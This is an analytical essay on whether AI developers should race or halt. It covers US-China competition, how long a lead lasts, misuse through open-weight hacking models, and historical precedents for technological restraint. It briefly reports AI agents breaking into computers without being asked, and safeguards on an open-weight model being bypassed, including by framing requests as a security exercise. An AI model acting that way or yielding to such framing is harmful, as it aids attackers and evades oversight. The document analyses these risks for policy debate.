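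State media have an obvious interest in this interpretation, but it is easy to reach from Amodei's own text, in which he promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Under the logic Rhodium describes, if AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if something also slows China. To Beijing, an offer to slow down together can look like a way to keep China behind when it comes with a request to cut off China's chips.

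None of this shows that China would refuse a fairer offer. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to the slowdown debate by warning against "vicious competition" and calling for all sides to develop AI together, though such statements commit China to nothing. The September 2026 hotline on AI incidents is a more practical step. It could help the two governments avoid mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it does not oblige anyone to build AI more slowly.

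The evidence better fits a China that is trying hard to catch up in chips and spread its AI widely than one racing to build superintelligence. China's priorities could change quickly. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would make an extraordinary effort once it understood what was at stake, and American talk of winning could convince it of those stakes.

### What a Chinese lead would cost

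Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay Situational Awareness also gives one of the fullest accounts of what would follow if China won. It draws on the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be equally decisive. The leading country might even find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. At home, a dictator with robot police and near-perfect lie detection might never lose power.

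Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He adds that even if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls this "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. To field drones, a country with a better model still needs people to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the soldiers and move the equipment. One country might have the best model while the other has AI in more factories and weapons.

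The objection works well against the Gulf War comparison. The coalition won with weapons it had already built in large numbers and trained people to use, whereas a country with a nine-month lead in AI would still have to make its new weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build the factories, but that would also take time. His argument is stronger for hacking, which needs no factories. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to, and a much more capable system might cripple an army that depends on software.

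Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI too dangerous for Americans to control would obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes considers both AI that obeys Beijing and AI that doesn't. His warning about a preventive attack, with Taiwan and American AI projects as possible targets, is harder to answer.

Max Tegmark, who organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence, calls the contest "not an arms race but a suicide race". His essay *The Hopium Wars* attacks what he calls the "entente delusion". In an earlier essay, Amodei had proposed an entente, or coalition of democracies, that would scale AI up quickly, deny chips to its adversaries, gain military superiority, and then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that gave up competing. Tegmark says this would make China race too, and that both sides would lose everything, whoever won, because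 people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

Tegmark wants both countries to develop "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals, and to hold back AGI until its makers can give numerical safety guarantees. Each country would adopt such standards for its own protection, as it does for medicines and aircraft. But a government that believes it can control AGI would not see the danger to itself, so the plan depends on persuading both governments that he is right about control.

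One reader of the essay suggested that the real disagreement is over whether people should fear permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control. Simple arithmetic supports this. If whoever builds superintelligence has a 90% chance of losing control of it, the builder's nationality matters in only one case in ten, but if the chance is 10%, it matters in nine cases out of ten and Amodei's fear of Beijing deserves far more weight.

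### A lead as a budget of time

Careful builders want a lead partly so that they can pause development to work on safety. A developer 12 months ahead can stop for up to 12 months before a rival moving at the same speed catches up. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Aschenbrenner imagines pausing for six months at the most dangerous moment, which would be possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month lead.

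Slowing down makes the budget last longer than stopping does. Suppose the leader works at a fraction f of its full speed, while the rival advances at r times that full speed. A lead of g months then lasts for this many months:

g ÷ (r − f)

If f is as large as r or larger, the rival never catches up.

| Lead | Rival's speed compared with the leader's full speed | Leader stops | Leader works at half speed |
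|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | the same | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | the same | 9 months | 18 months |
| 9 months | 60% | 15 months | 7.5 years |
| 9 months | double | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | the same | 3 months | 6 months |

Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, thinks the favourable third row is closest to the truth. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Because adding researchers and experiments brings diminishing returns, he estimates that this advantage makes the American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast. The Chinese company would then advance at about 53% of the American company's full speed, so an American company working at half speed would lose only about one month of its lead over three years.

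America would have another protection even if China's models were as good as its own. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces. Parrack concludes that America has room to slow down.

His estimate of research speed is hard to reconcile with the recent record. If compute determined the speed of research, the gap between American and Chinese models should have been widening, yet Chinese developers stayed within months of the leading models until at least the summer of 2026. They may have kept up by copying the Americans, in which case they would slow down when the Americans did. Or Chinese researchers may get more out of each chip than he assumes, which would bring the contest closer to the second row. Alexander finds no good evidence that Chinese models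 use compute more efficiently.

A spy who copied a finished model's parameters for China would wipe out the lead at once, and Parrack calls a lead that China can steal this way "functionally illusory". He cites a 2024 study by the think tank RAND to argue that AI companies are not on course to withstand a hostile state. Time spent improving security could therefore protect more of the lead than it uses up.

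Because American companies compete with each other, no single one can use the country's whole lead over China to slow down. The United States has a nine-to-one advantage in compute, but a single company's advantage is only 3.5 to one. A company that is nine months ahead of China and one month ahead of the next American developer can pause for only one month before it loses its lead. This is why Amodei wants American companies to slow down together.

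Rushing AI development can cause delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its AI agents. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might be just as fast overall, but one company's setbacks can't show that rushing loses more time than it saves.

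Faster progress shrinks the budget too, as the fourth row of the table shows. People measure a lead by how long the rival took to reach a given level in the past. If AI begins to speed up its own development in both countries, the rival will make the same progress in much less time. And if alignment needs decades of work, as some in the halt camp believe, even a two-year lead is far too short.

### What safety rules cost

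Alexander argues that the rules governments were considering, such as California's SB 53, would cost too little to decide the race. These laws require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with mass killing. He estimates that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, while training a next-generation model would cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of demands, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

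He equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 2% increase in costs would shorten the lead by about three to six days.

Alexander also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and legislators passed ten such measures. Ten increases of 10% each would cut the advantage from ten to just under four and shorten the lead by about five to ten months. That would be serious, but the laws he discusses are far from having that effect.

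By comparison, he cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China would cut America's advantage to about two to one. He complains that some people who say safety rules would hand victory to China, among them Trump's adviser David Sacks, have also worked to loosen controls on chips. Anyone whose main concern was beating China would start by controlling chip sales. Some safety measures would also help America compete, since secure data centres keep spies out and devices that track chips make smuggling harder.

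This is a convincing answer to Johnson's suggestion that companies should regulate themselves because of China. It does not settle whether America can adopt the slower pace Amodei wants, or halt, without losing too much of its lead over China. Either would delay American AI by months or years rather than days. On halting, Alexander replies that most of its advocates want China to stop too.

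## Criminals, terrorists and freely available models

States compete to build the most capable AI model, but criminals and terrorists only need to get hold of a model that someone else has built.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define misuse as people deliberately using AI to do harm, and note that the AI may be working as its designers intended. They fear that one motivated person with AI's help could do what once took a team of experts. Solving alignment would only partly remove this danger. A careful developer could build a model that reliably refused to help criminals, but another might not, and anyone who can alter a model can train it to stop refusing.

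The careful builders fear that malicious people would build the most powerful AI first. A criminal gang is very unlikely to do so, because the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A better version of the argument is that a careful company that builds the most capable model can decide who uses it first.

### How a malicious user gets a model

A criminal can try to trick a model into helping through a company's service, steal a copy of a model, or download an open-weight one. A company that runs its own service can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It cannot do this when people run the model on their own computers.

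The Chinese company Z.ai faced this problem in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at hacking that it delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told them that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

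GLM-5.3's safeguards turned out to be weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report simulated tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) at Epoch AI later had a similar experience. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* reports that GLM-5.3 carried out realistic attacks for them without refusing after they described the work as a security exercise, which a criminal could also do.

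Z.ai defends open release by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, rather than a few companies controlling them. The argument has some force, because these groups maintain code that much of the internet depends on, and few of them could expect to be invited to a restricted programme.

### A head start for defenders

An attacker needs only one usable flaw in a piece of software, while its maintainers have to fix every serious flaw and get users to install the fixes. Careful builders argue that defenders therefore need the strongest AI before attackers have anything similar. Amodei thinks that with the right choices, developers can make the risks of AI "very small", though never zero.

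Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Instead of releasing the model generally, the company gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

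Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. The maintainers still had much of the usual 90 days to fix a flaw before its publication, but some had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck checks Anthropic's public records after almost five months. He counts 26,153 possible flaws, of which Anthropic had reported about one in ten to maintainers. Its ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed while its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not explain the difference. Even the higher figure is under 2% of the total. At the same pace, Anthropic would need nearly four more years just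 to report the rest.

That calculation makes the backlog look worse than it is, since many of the findings will prove minor or mistaken. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The calculation also leaves out repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own products. Early access seems to have helped large organisations with security staff a good deal, and volunteers much less.

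Some experts doubt that Mythos Preview gave defenders much of an advantage. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. He also objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users have the fix would put them at risk. That is a reasonable explanation, but withholding the details leaves outsiders unable to check the company's claims. Mozilla's results and the model's success in simulated attacks run by Britain's AI Security Institute are evidence against Schneier's view. If he is right, though, attackers already had comparable tools and the head start was shorter than Anthropic believed.

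So far, there is little sign of the wave of attacks that early access was meant to prevent. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity discussed data for the first half of 2026 showing that people were reporting far more flaws than before, but that the number attackers exploited was not growing from year to year. The data end before the release of GLM-5.3 and count flaws rather than damage, so they cannot rule out a later increase or a few very harmful attacks.

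### Where the dangerous capabilities come from

The halt camp can reply that defenders needed the head start Anthropic gave them only because Anthropic had built the model. On this view, frontier developers create abilities that criminals could never have produced themselves, and those abilities then spread through theft, imitation and falling costs.

The record of open-weight models supports the claim that capabilities spread quickly. GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues found that it too could build complete attacks on its own. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two slightly older open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and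 Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one of the same models, GLM-5.2, released in June. It was similar in hacking ability to a closed model from February, and in overall ability to one from December.

The gap may not be shrinking steadily. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rates GLM-5.3 as roughly on par with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would put it slightly behind Mythos Preview. Under all these estimates, defenders still have well under a year.

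It is harder to show that stopping the leading companies would have prevented the spread. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise hacking tasks, so the model's skills did not come entirely from copying. If the American companies alone had stopped, Z.ai might have produced a similar model somewhat later, and defenders would have had no Mythos Preview to prepare with. The halt camp's reply is therefore strongest for a halt that also covers developers like Z.ai, which most of the camp wants. Even under that halt, no one could recall the models people have already downloaded.

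A worldwide halt would still change the defenders' task. At present, each new frontier model gives them a few months' advantage and then gives attackers a stronger tool. After a halt, attackers would catch up once, and defenders could work through the flaws that existing models can find, with no better model exposing thousands more. But if one developer secretly carried on, defenders might face attackers with stronger AI than their own. A careful builder who expects cheating therefore has good reason to keep supplying defenders with newer models, while someone who thinks a halt would hold can reasonably want to stop producing new threats.

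### What falling costs do to both plans

A model that is too expensive for most criminals at first doesn't stay expensive for long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If that continues, a task that costs $13,000 now will cost $1,000 in a year and about $77 in two.

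They calculated the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop.

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. The table applies these estimates to the same $13,000 task. Its last row assumes that the decline slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year.

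| Fall in the cost of use | Cost now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | $13,000 | $2,600 | $520 |
| 10-fold a year | $13,000 | $1,300 | $130 |
| 13-fold a year | $13,000 | $1,000 | $77 |
| 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold | $13,000 | about $350 | about $37 |

Real crimes may not become cheaper at these rates. None of the five tests measures hacking, and answering biology questions is very different from working in a laboratory. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finishing real work also involves retries, checks and human supervision, whose cost probably falls more slowly. In Ament and colleagues' experiment, for example, each successful attack used only about $1,000 of computing, but the team had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing. But criminals could share such preparation, so only the first group would have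 to pay for it.

All these figures are for using an existing model, not training one. The 3.5-fold yearly rise in training costs applies to the largest new models, because developers keep making them bigger. Training a model that only matches an old one gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 49% a year. That alone would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to $67 million after one year and $45 million after two. If researchers also cut the computing needed to train the same model by two-thirds each year, the cost would fall to about $22 million after one year and $5 million after two.

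A halt would therefore have to cover ever smaller projects, starting with a handful of giant companies and later reaching start-ups and universities, whose computing is harder to distinguish from ordinary work when governments monitor chips. Banning research into better algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would slow this expansion. But limits on training would not stop people from running existing models. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models.

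Freely available models also weaken the careful builders' plan, because defenders keep losing their head start. An attacker may be able to download a similar model within about half a year, and soon afterwards can afford to use it many times. Lower prices also help defenders, who can scan more code. But in Anthropic's programme the bottleneck was the time people needed to check and repair flaws, and that work does not become 13 times cheaper each year.

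### Speeding up protection and delaying danger

Early access is an example of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones so that the protections arrive first. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002 and later applied it to AI. It appeals to people who think it is impossible to stop a technology altogether but possible to influence the order in which its parts arrive. A government could, for example, fund software repairs and vaccine research while restricting models that would help an attacker.

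The idea works best when protection and danger come from different technologies, as with seat belts and engines. But an AI that finds flaws for a company to repair can find the same flaws for a criminal to exploit. Developers can still control who gets the model and build tools that repair flaws as well as find them, but they cannot improve the defensive skill without also improving the offensive one.

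Protective work can also help attackers directly. When programmers publish a security fix, the change reveals where the old version was weak, and users remain exposed until they receive the update. Finding and exploiting such a weakness used to take a lot of time and expertise. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 could find and exploit weaknesses in this way for six releases of a popular web browser, using only information that was public at the time, although similar attempts on another browser failed. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then delivering them faster. They take no position on whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall, which their experiment couldn't settle.

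Delaying the release of dangerous AI requires the cooperation of everyone able to release it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for months, but Z.ai postponed its own open release by two weeks. A single developer with different views about openness can end the delay for everyone, just as a single developer that keeps building AI can undo a pause.

How much a delay achieves also depends on how quickly people can use the protection. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and people have to agree to take it. Five months of early access might be enough to secure a browser but achieve little against a new disease. For biological threats, careful builders have to rely much more on keeping dangerous abilities away from malicious users, which is hardest when a model's weights are openly released.

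## Earlier cases of restraint, and races run on mistaken fears

The careful builders expect someone to build superintelligence whether or not they do. People have been just as sure about other dangerous technologies. Some raced against a rival who had already dropped out, and others expected inventions that hardly anyone went on to build.

### The race against a German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to support American work on it. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. This was an early form of the duty-to-build argument.

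American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, as Wellerstein explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). Arthur Compton, who led the research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that its physicists were as well informed as he was. They were as well informed, but they thought a bomb would be much harder to build.

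That same June, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief and his physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). Meanwhile, the Americans were moving from research to production, and by 1944 they were spending 0.4% of their national income on the Manhattan Project.

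British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany's atomic bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final until someone had explained away every sign to the contrary. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

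### The man who left

Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Rotblat said he had joined only because he feared the Germans. When he saw how much money and labour the American effort needed, he doubted that Germany could match it during a war. He was also shocked when Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies.

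Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the way to New York. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, spent the rest of his career in medical physics, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for his work against nuclear weapons.

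Rotblat also describes why others stayed. Many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, he says, were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Of these reasons, only ending the war with Japan was a new moral purpose for the project. A researcher who joins an AI company to forestall a worse one could face the same choice, and might do well to decide beforehand what evidence would justify leaving.

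The Bulletin's article accepts that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Even a small chance that only Hitler would have one justified a great deal. By late 1944, the case for continuing was much weaker. One reader adds that the Allies had other ways to stop a German bomb, such as sabotaging the supply of heavy water from Norway, which they did with some success.

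*Are you really in a race?*, an essay that compares these events with AI, suggests that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That figure is a guess, because the Cold War might have prompted a similar effort soon afterwards. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the war, with the help of secrets its spies had stolen from the Americans. The essay also mentions that American analysts had made the opposite mistake with the Soviets, expecting them to need ten years.

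### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American analysts warned that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of these missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap".

The estimates of Soviet strength in mid-1961 shrank as the evidence improved:

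| Who made the estimate | When | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | 1960 | about 200 |
| US Army and Navy | 1960 | about 50 |
| US Air Force, dissenting from the joint estimate | September 1961 | about 50 |
| Joint intelligence estimate | September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, looking back | 1963 | 4, apart from the test range |

The 1960 figures come from *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's history of the episode. Satellite photographs then helped analysts make the sharp cut in the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*. The last figure comes from a later estimate, and the US State Department has published both estimates. America had about 40 ICBMs in 1961, and Bird and Bird think it had probably been ahead since 1959.

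The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were mass-producing missiles. The US Air Force, which stood to gain the most money from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, did not think anyone had meant to mislead. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he says the Air Force misread very limited information. With so little evidence, even honest analysts could easily favour the estimate that suited their own service.

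The clever outside analysts at RAND, which advised the Air Force, did no better. They saw only the Air Force's figures and mostly did not know that other agencies disagreed, according to a chapter by Fred Kaplan in Bird and Bird's collection. One of them, Daniel Ellsberg, worked 70-hour weeks and did not join the pension scheme because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. When he saw the new estimate in 1961, he realised that it invalidated most of the studies he had spent years on.

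By then, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic attack. McNamara said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) that the country had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 launchers on submarines. He argued that a country's security depended on planning for "a worst plausible case". If both sides follow this rule, each prepares for more weapons than the other has, which gives the other a real reason to build more.

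But the Soviets had decided to deploy very few of a cumbersome early missile while they developed a smaller one, and by October 1963 they had between 105 and 120 launchers in operation. The Americans were badly wrong about the size of the Soviet force in 1961 but right that a large one was coming. Similarly, evidence that China is not currently racing to build superintelligence is a poor guide to what it would do once it could make enough of its own chips.

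Satellites could settle the argument about missiles by counting them, but nobody can count a rival's AI that way. Progress in AI is also relatively easy to fake, according to the Bulletin's article, which cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, so a country might spend heavily to match an ability its rival had only faked. This is less of a problem with publicly released models, which anyone can test.

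### Technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2022, argued that the world "barely pursues any technologies", including many valuable ones. Hardly anyone tries to clone people or edit the genes of embryos, although no treaty binds every country and such work might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Economic pressure can be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

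Her colleagues later looked at three cases in more detail. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, they estimate that cooling the planet by geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research on it. In the United States, safety rules made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers did not try it until regulators had approved several vaccines by other means.

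These cases show that social disapproval, backed by regulation, can delay something very valuable. But AI Impacts acknowledges that the benefits would have gone mostly to society at large, and that no single company could have collected them. AI developers, by contrast, expect to collect much of the value they create.

Weapons make a better comparison, since a government that gives one up may lose an advantage over its rivals. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The United States never built a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that nobody built.

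Governments may have dropped some of these projects because they were expensive or redundant. If so, those decisions are weak evidence that governments would give up a technology they thought could decide a war. Maas agrees that motives are difficult to separate, but finds a few cases in which leaders seem to have acted out of concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. These cases refute the idea that people always build whatever they can, but they don't show how likely people are to refrain from building superintelligence.

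In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander questions whether new technologies normally create a race. He points out that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that let them rule the world. A few inventors and companies got rich, and every developed country ended up with the technology. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, whereas a country two years behind in AI would still have AI, only slightly worse.

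He makes an exception for an AI that improves itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes unbeatable. But he thinks such an AI would change too quickly for anyone to keep control of it. He therefore accuses some people of inconsistency for calling AI too ordinary to need alignment but too important to let China win.

Some Astral Codex Ten readers objected that America's lead in cars had lasted for more than half a century and helped it in two world wars. Others replied that the German army relied on horses because Germany lacked oil and factories, not because it had lost a race to invent the car. A more serious problem for Alexander's argument today is that he wrote it before GPT-5 came out, and leading companies now think they may be close to automating AI research. Self-improvement could also take many months instead of one night. That might be fast enough to give the leader a decisive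 advantage but slow enough for a careful developer to notice and correct problems, which is the situation careful builders are preparing for.

### Three attempts to hold back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, though nobody had shown that this would happen. Researchers complied until February 1975, when some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous.

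Nobody policed the pause, but the field was small and its members mostly knew what the others were doing. The pause briefly delayed research, and safer laboratories then added to its cost. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded, who could lose their grants for breaking them. A San Francisco team competing to copy the insulin gene broke the rules by using a piece of DNA before regulators had approved it. As evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared, the institutes relaxed the rules. Many in the halt camp want something similar for AI, but the scientists at Asilomar could study the danger in small, contained experiments.

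The ban on biological weapons began with unilateral restraint. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced these weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The country gave up little, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Most governments then joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 but had no routine inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Are you really in a race?* attributes this at least partly to a Soviet belief that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989.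 President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

The United States really had given up its biological weapons, but it could not prove this to a suspicious rival. A careful company or country that unilaterally stopped work on AI could have the same difficulty. Soviet deception about biological weapons was not disastrous for the United States because the Soviet programme never gave Moscow a decisive advantage. Careful builders fear that a secret AI project would give its owner such an advantage.

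An agreement on nuclear testing held much better. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could check on the others from outside their borders, with satellites, seismometers and aircraft that sampled the air for radioactive dust. They couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so they left underground testing legal.

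All three moved their tests underground, although some of these leaked radioactive material. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and both superpowers tested more after 1963 than before. Its members had agreed to give up only tests that they could do without and that their rivals could detect.

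### Where AI differs

Maas thinks restraint is easier when a technology takes a long time to develop and earns nothing along the way. Companies can sell each new AI model while they work on the next, so a halt would cost them money immediately. The scientists who paused in 1974 had no biotechnology industry to oppose them. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering research would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field.

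Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an order because the government ran it. But AI belongs to many private developers in several countries, and any of them might continue after the others stopped.

A nuclear test shakes the ground, but training an AI model produces no such signal. AI Impacts notes that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. It also points out that most technologies become more dangerous as people build more of them. Two nuclear power plants are about twice as risky as one, so a rule that most companies obey prevents most of the harm. But if one superintelligence could kill everyone, a single breach of the rule could be enough for that to happen.

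People also disagree about whether the danger from AI exists, whereas after Hiroshima nobody doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy a city. An AI accident might persuade more people, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did with nuclear power, but nobody can be sure what conclusion they would draw. AI Impacts argues that Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

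Restraint could be easier with AI than with weapons in one respect. Governments can gain weapons by cheating on a weapons ban, but they would gain nothing by secretly building an AI they can't control, and they might die with everyone else. Grace compares such an AI to machines that nobody builds because they are useless. But as with Tegmark's plan for "tool AI", this would deter only governments that doubted they could control superintelligence.

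## What the halt camp would have governments do, and whether it could be checked

The halt camp's most detailed plan comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would together stop work towards superintelligence and then bring in every other country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

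### The terms of MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in each training run. Anyone could use up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Larger runs would be illegal, though the body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

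These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they propose limiting training compute instead, with a margin in case training methods improve.

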